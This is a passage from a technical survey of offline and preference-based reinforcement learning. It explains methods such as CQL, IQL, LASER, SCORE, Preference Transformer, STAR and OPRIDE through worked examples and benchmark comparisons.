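$C(\Pi)$ measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the recorded states; $\bar\delta$ is the error of each refit, averaged over the data under the worst permitted policy; and $L(\Pi)$ is the loss from excluding the best policy. A larger set of policies increases $C(\Pi)$ and reduces $L(\Pi)$.

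BEAR does not have the behaviour policy's probabilities, so it must approximate the constraint. It draws a few actions from the learned policy and a few from the data, then compares the two samples using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is small when actions are about as similar to those in the other sample as to those in their own. With only four or five actions per sample, the statistic cannot compare probabilities closely and mainly detects whether the samples occupy the same region.

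In the original experiments, BEAR learned from random, mediocre and expert data, whereas BCQ failed on random data and often performed much like behavioural cloning. The difference between staying within the data's support and matching the data is greatest when the data are random, because every action is in the support but a policy that matches the data acts at random.

The approximation has less theoretical support than the constraint. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which built on BEAR, found unstable value estimates on some narrow datasets and noted that support for the statistic was mostly empirical. Kumar and colleagues had themselves seen performance fall in some long training runs.

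### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) leaves the policy unrestricted and makes the Q-function pessimistic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train it by minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big].$$

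The squared error is the usual loss for fitting value estimates to the Bellman target. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum estimate over all actions, recorded or not, so minimising it lowers the highest estimates most. Subtracting the average estimate for recorded actions pushes their values up, which offsets this reduction. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

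The penalty lowers each action's value in proportion to the action's share of $\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ minus its share of the records, and raises the value if this difference is negative. If the current estimates are 5 for lifting the pot by its lid, 3 for the ladle and 0 for pouring, their shares of the sum are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Their shares of the records are 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The penalty therefore lowers the lid's value sharply, barely changes the ladle's and raises the value of pouring.

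In the one-state example, the penalty simplifies to $\alpha\log(1+e^{w})$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a starting weight of $w = 0.1$, the first three refits give 0.076, 0.035 and $-0.035$. Once $w$ is negative, the recorded action $a$ has the higher value, so the policy picks it. The estimates settle near $-0.67$ for $a$ and $-1.35$ for $b$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first refit raises $w$ to 0.127, and the estimates keep growing.

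Even in the successful run, CQL estimates the value of $a$ as below zero, although the logs record that $a$ earns nothing. This pessimism is deliberate. Kumar and his co-authors prove, for values in a table and for some simple approximators, that a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the estimated value of the policy at or below its true value. They also compared predictions with actual discounted returns on a Hopper medium-expert dataset. CQL's predictions were 43 too low on average, and BEAR's were 66 too high. Taking the lower estimate of two ordinary Q-networks gave predictions that were 3.7 million too high.

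CQL doesn't need a model of the behaviour policy, only recorded actions. Kumar and his co-authors considered this an advantage on datasets from several policies, where such a model is hard to fit. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, CQL scored 98.7, while the best earlier method in their comparison scored 11.3.

It does pay a price for rare actions, however. They show that an idealised version of CQL maximises the return estimated from the data minus a penalty proportional to

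$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ gives the recorded frequencies. In the soup example this expression is 0 for copying the cooks, 0.11 for always pouring and 9 for always using the ladle. A large $\alpha$ would therefore preserve the habit of pouring. In this respect CQL is closer to matching the data distribution than to staying within its support.

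Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this excess caution. They replace CQL's one-step target with a multi-step target computed from the recorded trajectory, which brings the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's values. Their version consistently outperformed one-step methods on D4RL.

### Learning values from recorded actions alone

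*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), the method that Kostrikov and his co-authors introduced, never computes the value of an unrecorded action during training. It learns a second function, $V(s)$, as a stand-in for the value of the best recorded action in a state. The loss for $V$ is

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$ the solution is the ordinary average of the recorded actions' values. With $\tau = 0.9$, an action whose value lies above $V$ counts nine times as much as one the same distance below, so $V$ moves up towards the good actions. Statisticians call the solution an *expectile*.

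For the cooks, who pour nine times in ten, $V$ is 1 at $\tau = 0.5$, 2.1 at 0.7, 5 at 0.9 and 9.2 at 0.99. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest value of any recorded action, which is 10 here. If the good action is rarer, $\tau$ has to be higher for $V$ to get equally close to that value.

A separate squared-error loss then fits the Q-function to the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. Keeping the two losses apart prevents IQL from overvaluing an action that sometimes turns out well by chance. The fast stir from the earlier example leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the 0.9 expectile of its outcomes is 9. IQL takes the expectile only over actions and averages over outcomes, so it gets the true value, 5.

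In the one-state example, $a$ is the only recorded action, so $V$ equals $w$ for every $\tau$. The estimates therefore shrink to zero, as they do under BCQ's rule. Neither loss uses $Q(b)$, which is still $2w$.

The policy must also avoid choosing actions by their Q-values alone, or it would pick $b$. IQL instead clones the recorded actions with unequal weights, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

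With $\beta = 0$ this is plain behavioural cloning, so the policy uses the ladle 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.3$ it does so 69% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ more than 99.9%. (These figures assume a policy that can represent separate actions. IQL's standard policy is a single bell curve, which can average left and right turns into a collision with the tree.)

Kostrikov and his co-authors compared IQL with earlier methods on nine datasets of running and six of a four-legged robot crossing a maze. The table gives each method's training time and average normalised scores.

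| Method | Running | Mazes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 52 | 17 | 10 minutes |
| TD3+BC | 75 | 27 | 20 minutes |
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 80 minutes |
| IQL | 77 | 63 | 20 minutes |

The three offline RL methods perform about equally well on the running tasks. The data for these tasks include many nearly optimal trajectories, so a method can do well without much stitching. The data for the medium and large mazes include few or none, so stitching is essential. IQL did better on these mazes with a larger $\tau$, which brings it closer to Q-learning over the recorded actions.

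### Choosing the settings without trial runs

Someone has to choose how cautious each of these methods should be. For IQL, Kostrikov and his co-authors used $\tau = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$ for the maze tasks, $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 3$ for running, and $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$ for the kitchen and robot-hand tasks. Researchers can test such settings in D4RL's simulators, but the owner of a kitchen robot would have to test them on the robot itself.

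Smaller design choices also affect performance. When Fujimoto and Gu removed CQL's adjustments to the underlying algorithm, such as a period of imitation at the start of training, its performance fell sharply on many tasks. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found five changes to IQL that each lowered its total score by 14% to 17%, including a higher $\tau$ and unnormalised rewards. Published scores therefore partly reflect how well researchers tuned a method to a benchmark they could test on.

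Average scores also hide bad episodes. When Fujimoto and Gu tested trained policies over ten episodes, the worst episode often scored far below the average for every offline algorithm they examined, including their own. TD3 trained online did not have this problem. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies reach unfamiliar states, which none of these restrictions on actions directly prevents.

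TD3+BC nonetheless became a standard baseline because it was simple. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced ReBRAC, which kept TD3+BC's basic design, added implementation choices from later work, and performed strongly on D4RL. Much of the progress after 2021 evidently came from better engineering of existing ideas.

### Generative policies that stay within the support

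BEAR relied on a rough statistic to enforce its support constraint. Recent methods instead build the constraint into the policy, using generative models far more capable than BCQ's. They often keep older ways of learning values. For example, *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) combines a generative policy with IQL's expectile loss.

*LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) begins with a *flow* model of the recorded actions. Each training step pairs a recorded action $a$ with a random point $z$, picks a point $x_t = (1-t)z + ta$ on the line between them, and trains a network to predict the direction $a - z$ at that point. Following the predicted directions from a new $z$ leads to an action like the recorded ones. The resulting *decoder* can map some values of $z$ to a left turn around the tree and others to a right turn.

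A second network, the latent policy, learns which $z$ to choose in each state. It can change how often each kind of action occurs, but the decoder still produces every action. In the soup example, the latent policy could always choose values of $z$ that decode to the ladle. In the one-state example, a perfect decoder turns every $z$ into $a$, so the error shrinks to zero.

A real decoder makes mistakes. If some $z$ decoded to force 1.2 and the latent policy settled on it, the estimates would grow by 8% per refit, as they did under BCQ with $\Phi = 0.2$. A decoder that changes smoothly with $z$ also makes errors because it can't jump from a left turn to a right turn, so some narrow band of $z$ must decode to actions in between. Zhang and his co-authors acknowledge that their method inherits the decoder's errors.

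They also found that staying within the support wasn't enough. In a simple two-dimensional task where agents had to go around a wall to reach a target, agents without a support constraint took OOD actions and failed. Many agents with only the constraint got stuck at the wall, because the latent policy had settled on a sharp peak in the Q-function that reflected no real advantage.

LASER addresses this by rewarding the latent policy for varied choices. It maximises the expected Q-value plus $\alpha$ times the policy's *entropy*, a measure of spread. The best policy under this objective chooses each $z$ with probability density proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. At $1/\alpha = 10$, the setting that Zhang and his co-authors found stable in every environment, a point with a Q-value 0.1 higher is about 2.7 times as likely. A narrow false peak therefore receives only some of the probability. In the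 wall task, this smoothed the Q-function and got the agents to the target.

The main test used 20 walking and manipulation tasks from OGBench, each with a clean and a noisy dataset, for 40 combinations in total. LASER reached at least 95% of the best method's average success rate in 34 of them and had a 100% success rate in 13. It outperformed the other flow-based methods overall, including one with IQL-trained values. On noisy data, the two strongest methods were LASER and ReFORM, an earlier support-constrained method. This fits the argument that a support constraint lets a policy avoid poor behavior found in its data.

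LASER used the same settings for its own components on every task, while several competitors used settings tuned to each environment and dataset. This eases the tuning problem but doesn't solve it, because the degree of pessimism in the value targets still varied by environment for all the methods, including LASER.

### Support constraints on real robots

Yu, Huey and their co-authors applied the same idea to a real robot in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026). Their method, SCORE, first trains a flow policy to imitate demonstrations recorded on the robot. It then freezes that policy and trains a *steering policy*, which chooses the flow's random input, by trial and error in a simulator. The reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeds. The combined policy then runs on the robot without further training.

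This differs from offline RL because the simulator supplies new experience. But the simulator, like a Q-function, can be wrong about actions the real robot never tried, and nothing during training corrects it. In a ball-pushing task, a policy trained without restrictions learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only under the simulator's contact physics.

On eight tasks with a multi-fingered hand on a robot arm, SCORE raised average success from the imitation policy's 37.8% to 89.9%, while the best competing method reached 59.5%. Success at picking up a credit card rose from 10% to 80%. SCORE also finished tasks in 36.8% fewer steps than the imitation policy, which suggests that it selected the faster behaviour already present in the demonstrations. A competing method that could only make small corrections to the imitation policy's actions used 19.0% fewer steps.

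SCORE's main version adds a small correction after the flow produces an action, so its support constraint is soft. A strict version without the correction performed worse but still beat the competing methods. Small deviations from the recorded actions apparently help with delicate finger movements.

SCORE's advantage over distribution matching was especially clear in one task, where the imitation policy succeeded 30% of the time. Yu and colleagues trained a distribution-matching method with five strengths of penalty for departing from the demonstrations. Weak penalties produced behaviour that failed on the real robot, and the strongest preserved the imitation policy's mistakes. The best intermediate penalty reached a 60% success rate, compared with 100% for SCORE.

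A policy under a support constraint can only choose behavior that the demonstrations contain. In a cube-pinching task, the researchers replaced some clean demonstrations with ones in which the operator missed or dropped the cube and tried again. The imitation policy did no better, but SCORE's success rose from 40% to 100%, because the steering policy could now choose to recover from a failed grasp. In another test, they steered policies trained on other objects towards picking up a carrot. Steering raised success from 22% to 67% for a policy trained to grasp bottles, which already made the necessary pinch occasionally, but failed for a policy trained to grasp cups, which never pinched.

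## Learning a reward from preferences, then applying conservative offline RL

CQL, IQL and the other conservative methods need a reward for every recorded step. When people have only compared clips, the most direct approach is the *two-step method*, which fits a reward model to the comparisons, uses it to score the whole dataset, and then runs offline RL as usual.

### From a few labels to a policy

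For Hopper's medium-expert dataset, the first step is to fit a reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ to its 100 labelled pairs of clips, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The labels compare whole clips, but the model returns a number for a single state and action, so it can also score steps that no labelled clip contains. Applying it to the dataset turns every record $(s,a,s')$ into $(s,a,\hat r(s,a),s')$. In the second step, an algorithm such as IQL trains on these records, treating the predicted rewards as measured ones and making no further use of the labels.

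The best argument for this approach is that it mostly reuses existing methods. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* analyses a pessimistic actor-critic algorithm that learns from numerical scores for whole trajectories. Learning from comparisons instead requires changing only the reward-fitting loss, from squared-error regression to logistic regression. Any advance in offline RL carries over in the same way.

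The method also needs little human labelling. For *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled clips from 12 datasets themselves. Most datasets took at most ten minutes to label, and the rest took one to two hours. With rewards learned from those labels, IQL averaged 83.7 on four running datasets, compared with 84.4 with the true rewards.

The third advantage is that once every step has a reward, Q-learning can stitch parts of recorded runs into a new run that nobody has seen or compared with another. On four of D4RL's medium and large mazes, where stitching matters most, IQL averaged 49.4 with Kim and colleagues' learned rewards and 58.8 with the true rewards.

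### What the labels leave open

The preference loss depends only on the rewards of steps in labelled clips. Suppose a robot stirs soup at some speed between 0 and 1, and every action leads back to the same state. In the labelled clips, people mostly preferred stirring at 0.6 to stirring at 0.2. The dataset also includes unlabelled runs at 0.8, but no runs at 1.0. The table gives the reward per step under two possible reward models, a straight line (A) and a curve (B).

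| Speed | In labelled clips | In the records | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | yes | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | no | yes | 4 | 1 |
| 1.0 | no | no | 5 | −3 |

For one-step clips, both models give a probability of 0.88 that a person prefers a speed of 0.6 to 0.2, so they have the same loss. More comparisons of those two speeds would not change this.

Suppose B is right, but training produces A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, stirring at 0.6 forever has a true value of 30. If the Q-network continues A's straight line beyond the data, ordinary Q-learning settles on full speed, which has an estimated value of 50 but a true value of −30. A method that allows only recorded actions settles on 0.8, which has an estimated value of 40 and a true value of 10.

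The data restriction prevents the worst outcome here, but the policy still does not choose the best recorded action. Speed 0.8 is in the support, and neither BCQ nor IQL penalizes a recorded action for having an uncertain reward. Usually, a much smaller share of the recorded steps is labelled than in this example. The Hopper labels, for instance, cover at most 1% of the dataset.

Reward errors and value errors can also make each other worse. A reward that is 0.1 too high at every step raises the Q-value by 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the reward model overestimates rewards near the edge of the data, the Q-values rise more steeply there, so the Q-network extrapolates a steeper trend to actions outside the data.

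A policy *over-optimises* a learned reward when it keeps improving on that reward while getting worse on the true one. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) reports this on D4RL's running tasks. It plots both rewards during training for an unrestricted policy and for one penalised for departing from a cloned policy. In several cases, the learned reward rose while the true reward fell. Both policies trained in the simulator, so they could correct their estimates of what an action would lead to from real experience, but their reward still came from the fitted model. Reward error can therefore cause over-optimisation even without offline value errors.

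### Rewards that depend on the rest of the clip

One source of reward error is the assumption that a clip's appeal is the sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. People don't judge videos this way. Salting soup a second time can be bad even if the first time was good, and one spill can outweigh a minute of careful stirring.

Preference Transformer replaces the plain sum with a weighted one. In place of each clip's total, the Bradley-Terry formula uses

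$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, produces both. In one maze clip, the weight spiked as the simulated ant turned right towards the goal; in another, it spiked as the ant flipped over.

Kim and colleagues compared Preference Transformer with a standard single-step reward model and with an older kind of network that has memory but doesn't weight steps by importance. They used between 100 and 1,000 labelled pairs per dataset and trained every policy with IQL. Preference Transformer averaged 49.4 on the mazes, compared with 24.3 for the network with memory and 20.2 for the single-step model. On the running tasks, the averages were 83.7, 71.0 and 62.4. The differences were smaller on the robot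 arm tasks, where success rates were 74.7%, 68.7% and 72.8%. With 300 human labels, Preference Transformer also trained Hopper to do double backflips. The single-step reward failed to teach this, presumably because it can't count rotations.

The running results look less reliable after a re-run by Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. With the same human labels, their single-step model scored 64.3 on Hopper's medium-replay data, where Kim and colleagues had got 11.6. Over the four running datasets, Preference Transformer's advantage shrank from 21 points to 3. Gao and colleagues note that choices such as how to normalise the rewards can affect performance significantly, so much of the original advantage on running may come from the implementation rather than the weighted rewards.

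Reward learning uses the weights to fit the preference labels, but IQL then trains on $\hat r_t$ alone. An error in the reward of a low-weight step hardly affects the fit, so the labels do little to correct it, but IQL still trains on the full error.

Gao and colleagues' own method, Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL), addresses a different mistake, crediting an action for a lucky outcome. In their example, a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. The safe action is better on average. There are four labeled comparisons. The good state is preferred to the neutral one in two of them and to the bad one in the third, and the neutral state is preferred to the bad one in the fourth. The risky action therefore ends well in three of the five clips that show it.

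A single-step reward model can fit these labels in many ways. It might assign 0 to the risky action, 2 to the good state and −2 to the bad state. It might also assign 1 to the action, 1 to the good state and −3 to the bad state, which leaves every clip's total unchanged. Gao and colleagues trained such a model 500 times. It predicted all the labels correctly in every run, but in almost half of them it assigned the risky action a higher reward than the safe one.

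(This need not ruin the policy. If the safe route is worth 0, the risky action is worth −1.6 under either set of numbers, so an exact calculation would still reject it. The trouble starts when the value estimates for the later states are poor, which in offline RL they often are.)

HPL makes the reward depend on what happened next. It first compresses the next $k$ steps of a clip into a short vector $z$, and fits a reward $\hat r(s,a\,|\,z)$ to the labels. To score a step in the large dataset, it then draws $N$ possible futures from a generative model trained on the unlabelled trajectories, and averages:

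$$\hat r(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat r(s,a\,|\,z_i).$$

If the risky action gets a reward of 1 when it ends well and −1 when it ends badly, its average reward is 0.2 over the labelled clips. It is −0.8 over the unlabelled data, which have the outcomes in their true proportions. Averaging over the unlabelled data makes good use of this large dataset, which the standard pipeline does not use until the reward model is finished.

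The main test used IQL with Kim and colleagues' human labels. HPL averaged 90.0 on the four running datasets, compared with 80.6 for Preference Transformer, 77.7 for a single-step reward and 99.7 for the true reward. HPL's lead over the other learned rewards was much larger when a robot hand had to turn a pen, using data from human demonstrations. HPL scored 70.9 there, while the other two scored 11.2 and 14.1, below the 36.4 from imitating the preferred clips. HPL also did better in most tests where the labelled clips and the unlabelled data came from different behaviour policies, as in the gamble.

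However, HPL averages over the futures that followed under the behaviour policy. If the cooks in the logs usually fumble after picking up a ladle, HPL lowers the reward for picking it up, even if the new policy would handle it well. Performance also fluctuated or fell when $k$ became too large, probably because long futures are hard to compress accurately.

### Keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable

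Even a better reward model will be wrong somewhere, so other researchers try to stop the policy from exploiting the model's errors. Xu and colleagues' method, PRC, restricts the actions directly. It trains a clone of the behaviour policy that outputs a single action $\pi_b(s)$ for each state, and the new policy can change each motor command in that action by at most $r$. This limit is a practical substitute for the ideal version, which allows any action that the behaviour policy would take with more than a threshold probability.

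In the stirring example, suppose the clone stirs at 0.5 and $r = 0.2$, so the policy can choose speeds from 0.3 to 0.7. Under the mistaken model A it chooses 0.7, which is worth 2.25 per step under B. That is worse than a speed of 0.6 but far better than full speed. However, the box has the same weakness as TD3+BC's squared distance. If the clone drives straight at the tree, a small box around its action contains only bad actions.

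On nine running datasets, PRC averaged 74.4. IQL averaged 65.3 with the same learned reward and 81.2 with true rewards. The policy penalised for moving away from the clone averaged 58.9, the unrestricted policy 57.9, and the clone itself 48.8. The penalised and unrestricted policies both started from the clone, so starting close to the data evidently wasn't enough. PRC's learned and true rewards rose and fell together during training.

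These results are weaker evidence about the offline problem than the title suggests. PRC trained its policy by running it in the simulator, which IQL did not do. The published version, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (2025), describes the second step as online RL on the learned reward. Xu and colleagues also used a million scripted labels per dataset and reported the best policy from any point in training. The owner of a kitchen robot would have a few hundred labels and no safe way to find the best policy. The comparison with the penalised and unrestricted policies is fairer, since they also trained in the simulator, and it supports a hard limit on actions.

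A hard limit doesn't help when every step of the mistaken behaviour is already in the data. Tu, Sun and colleagues give an example with a small map in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. One recorded run goes from the start through C to E and earns $2 + 2 = 4$. Another goes from the start through D to F and earns $1 + 1 = 2$. Runs from a different starting point include a step from D to E, which is worth 2. The stitched route from the start through D to E would therefore earn $1 + 2 = 3$, less than the recorded route through C.

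The learned reward model in the example agrees with all four labelled comparisons, but it assigns the steps of the stitched route rewards of 1.5 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. Q-learning estimates 4.5 for the route through D and 4 for the route through C, so it chooses D. No action on the route through D is OOD. Stitching, one of the main reasons to use the two-step method, allows two modest reward errors to cause a wrong decision.

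Their remedy, DTR, encourages the policy to follow whole recorded runs. The policy is a Decision Transformer, a hindsight-matching model trained to reproduce recorded actions when given the total reward that followed them. The best recorded run from the start has an estimated total of 4, so requesting a high total leads the policy through C. DTR also adds a term to the objective that favours actions with high Q-values. The weight on this term starts at zero and grows steadily during training, so the policy first learns to imitate good runs and later learns to stitch parts of different runs together. After training, the policy produces one action for each of five requested totals, and DTR takes the one with the highest Q-value.

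DTR also rescales each reward model's rewards before averaging them. Tu and colleagues found that a typical reward model gave almost the same reward to very different steps, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Stretching the rewards over a wider range after averaging fixed this but magnified the errors.

With crowdsourced human labels from Uni-RLHF, DTR averaged 82.9 on nine running datasets. IQL with a learned reward averaged 73.3, a Decision Transformer without Q-values 67.5, and an earlier design combining a transformer with Q-values 78.3. Keeping the weight on the Q-values constant lowered DTR's score to 79.6, and leaving out the rescaling lowered it to 80.3. With true rewards, the rescaling hurt performance, so it seems to help only when rewards are noisy. On six robot-hand datasets, DTR averaged 49.1 and IQL 38.1.

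The running tasks need little stitching, so these scores are only indirect evidence that DTR prevents bad stitches. The mazes are a better test. In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues ran DTR on the mazes using human labels from Kim and colleagues. DTR averaged 55.9, compared with 49.4 for Preference Transformer. Most of this gain came from the hardest maze dataset, where Preference Transformer scored 19.6 and DTR scored 47.1.

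STAR itself starts from an oddity in the Bradley-Terry loss. If the labels always favour one clip over another, the loss keeps falling as the difference between their totals grows, and no finite difference is large enough. With only 100 labels, the reward model can become extremely confident about a few clips for no good reason. STAR treats every label as slightly uncertain: it counts a label as $1-\varepsilon$ for the preferred clip and $\varepsilon$ for the other. The best difference between the totals is then

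$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Christiano and colleagues' assumed 10% rate of random answers, described earlier, also makes room for mistaken labels. In STAR, the main purpose is to keep the rewards moderate.

The second half of STAR addresses value error by training an additional, cautious Q-function, whose targets use a soft maximum over recorded actions only, and pulling the policy towards the actions it values highly. For a finite task with values in a table, Bai and colleagues prove that the cautious values never exceed those of ordinary Q-learning. In the stirring example, this half of STAR would rule out the jump to full speed. It would not help with speed 0.8, because that action is in the records and the cautious values use the same learned reward.

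The table gives Bai and colleagues' average results on the offline tests, all obtained with the same human labels. The robot-arm column shows success rates, and the other columns show normalised scores. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) does not use a separate reward model.

| Method | Mazes | Running | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, single-step learned reward | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| IQL, Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
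| IPL | 16.7 | 79.1 | 79.3 |
| DTR | 55.9 | 88.7 | 74.3 |
| STAR | 58.7 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| IQL, true reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The abstract reports a 29.7% improvement over the best earlier methods, but STAR's lead over DTR is about three points in each column, and IPL does better on the robot arm. On individual mazes, the standard deviations were 10 to 17 points for STAR and 4 to 15 for DTR, so the ranking of the two is uncertain. The first row repeats Kim and colleagues' original figures, and Gao and colleagues' re-run suggests these are too low for running.

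The evidence that both halves of STAR help comes from online training. On the running task Cheetah Run, with 100 scripted labels, the full method reached a return of 714. The return was 609 without the bounded margin, 580 without the cautious Q-function, and 492 without either. On the same task, STAR overestimated its values by 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods. The benefit might be larger offline, because an online learner can correct some value errors by acting, but Bai and colleagues didn't test this.

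### Choosing which clips to compare

All of these repairs take the labels as given. In their paper on reward-free representations, Yang and colleagues list a separate line of work that tries to learn more from each label. LiRE, for example, builds ranked lists of trajectories from people's comparisons. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes this furthest and uses as few as ten comparisons. A person has to be available to answer questions during training, but the clips all come from the dataset, so the robot doesn't move.

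One natural rule, asking about the clips whose rewards are most uncertain, can waste questions because many of those rewards don't affect which policy is best. The paper describes two actions that end the run and have uncertain rewards, alongside two others that lead to very good states. The best policy will never take the first two, so comparing them doesn't help to find it.

OPRIDE therefore looks for disagreement about values. It trains several reward models on the labels collected so far and a value function $V_i$ for each of them. It then asks about the two trajectories that maximise

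$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|.$$

Suppose one value function gives two trajectories values of 8 and 3, while another gives them 2 and 7. The expression equals $|(8-2)-(3-7)| = |6-(-4)| = 10$. The functions rank the trajectories in opposite orders, so the answer to a comparison will be evidence against one of them. If the values were 8 and 9 under one function and 2 and 3 under the other, the expression would be 0. These functions differ greatly in level but agree on the ranking, and a comparison couldn't distinguish them.

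After the last answer, OPRIDE scores the dataset with the average of its reward models and trains a policy with IQL, but with a lower discount factor wherever the value estimates disagree most. In the main experiments this affected about 30% of each training batch, with a discount of 0.7. With a reward of 1 and a next-state value of 10, the target falls from 10.9 at a discount of 0.99 to 8 at 0.7. A doubtful estimate then contributes less to the steps before it. (This is cautious only if future values are positive. The paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but comparisons alone don't fix the level of a learned reward, so someone has to set it.)

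The main test used simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with ten scripted comparisons of 50-step clips per task. The data were deliberately poor. Of the 1,000 trajectories for each task, 50 came from a competent but noisy program and 950 from a version of it that acted at random 80% of the time. On the ten tasks in the main comparison, OPRIDE's average normalised score is 67.3, although the paper prints 65.3, which doesn't match its own rows. The best baseline in that comparison, an earlier method that selects questions by their expected information, averaged 57.0. Preference Transformer averaged 31.4, and OPRL, which selects questions on which its reward models disagree, averaged 30.4. An appendix adds LiRE, which averages 60.5 on the same tasks. Over all 24 tasks in the paper, OPRIDE averages 61 and the information-based method 53.

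OPRIDE's scores varied widely between tasks: it scored 102 at pushing an object past a wall but only 18 at pushing one backwards. More comparisons helped on some tasks. In a separate test, its score on a hammer task rose from 50 with 10 comparisons to 76 with 20, then levelled off at about 80.

An ablation on seven tasks tests the two ideas separately. Preference Transformer averaged 46. Lowering the discount where values disagreed, with randomly chosen questions, gave 58. Choosing the questions by disagreement between reward models gave 57, while the value-based rule gave 83, so the choice of questions evidently did more than the discount. The largest gain was in a peg-insertion task, where the score rose from 14 with random questions to 79 with the value-based rule. Yang and colleagues also report that lowering the discount works much better than penalising doubtful rewards. However, their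 scores for the penalty are identical to those of an earlier method with random questions, so the two results probably differ in how the questions were chosen as well as in the penalty.

With ten comparisons on D4RL's mazes, OPRIDE's lead was smaller. It averaged 56.8 over six datasets, against 52.8 for the information-based method and 50.4 for Preference Transformer, and it scored only 27.5 and 21.5 on the two large mazes. Ten comparisons apparently help much more on short robot-arm tasks than on long maze routes.

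Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound for an idealised version of the algorithm. One part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded trajectories and another with the square root of the number of comparisons, so more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. When the comparisons only involve recorded clips, as in the experiments, the bound has a third term that depends on how well the data cover the states the best policy visits.

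They also tested OPRIDE on five Atari games, using preferences from real people. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game, more than the ten labels used in the earlier test. OPRIDE scored highest in all five games. In Breakout it scored 257, compared with 154 for the information-based method.

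## Hindsight matching: imitating recorded trajectories according to their outcome

The two-step method can introduce errors through both its reward model and its value estimates. Hindsight matching avoids errors in value estimates by training the policy through imitation.

Like behavioural cloning, it copies good and bad runs alike, but it labels each run with what it achieved. A run that ends with soup on the floor is a poor example of serving soup and a perfect example of spilling it. The policy learns to reproduce each run when given its label. After training, someone asks for the outcome they want, and the policy should act like the runs that achieved it. (Hindsight Preference Learning, despite its name, is a two-step method.)

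### One formula for many kinds of outcome

Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, showed that several existing methods solve versions of one problem, which they call *hindsight information matching* (HIM):

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z),\;\tau\sim\pi_z}\big[D(I(\tau),\, z)\big].$$

The *context* $z$ is the requested outcome, and $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ produces. The function $I$ summarises the trajectory, and $D$ measures how far that summary is from the request. If $D$ is the squared difference, a requested return of 10 and an achieved return of 7 give a loss of 9.

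The choice of $I$ determines the method.

| Summary $I(\tau)$ | Example of a request | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The pot is on the table | Goal relabelling |
| Discounted sum of rewards | A return of 10 | Decision Transformer |
| Histogram of rewards or other features | Half the time slow, half the time fast | Categorical Decision Transformer |
| The whole trajectory | Do what this recording shows | Bi-directional Decision Transformer |

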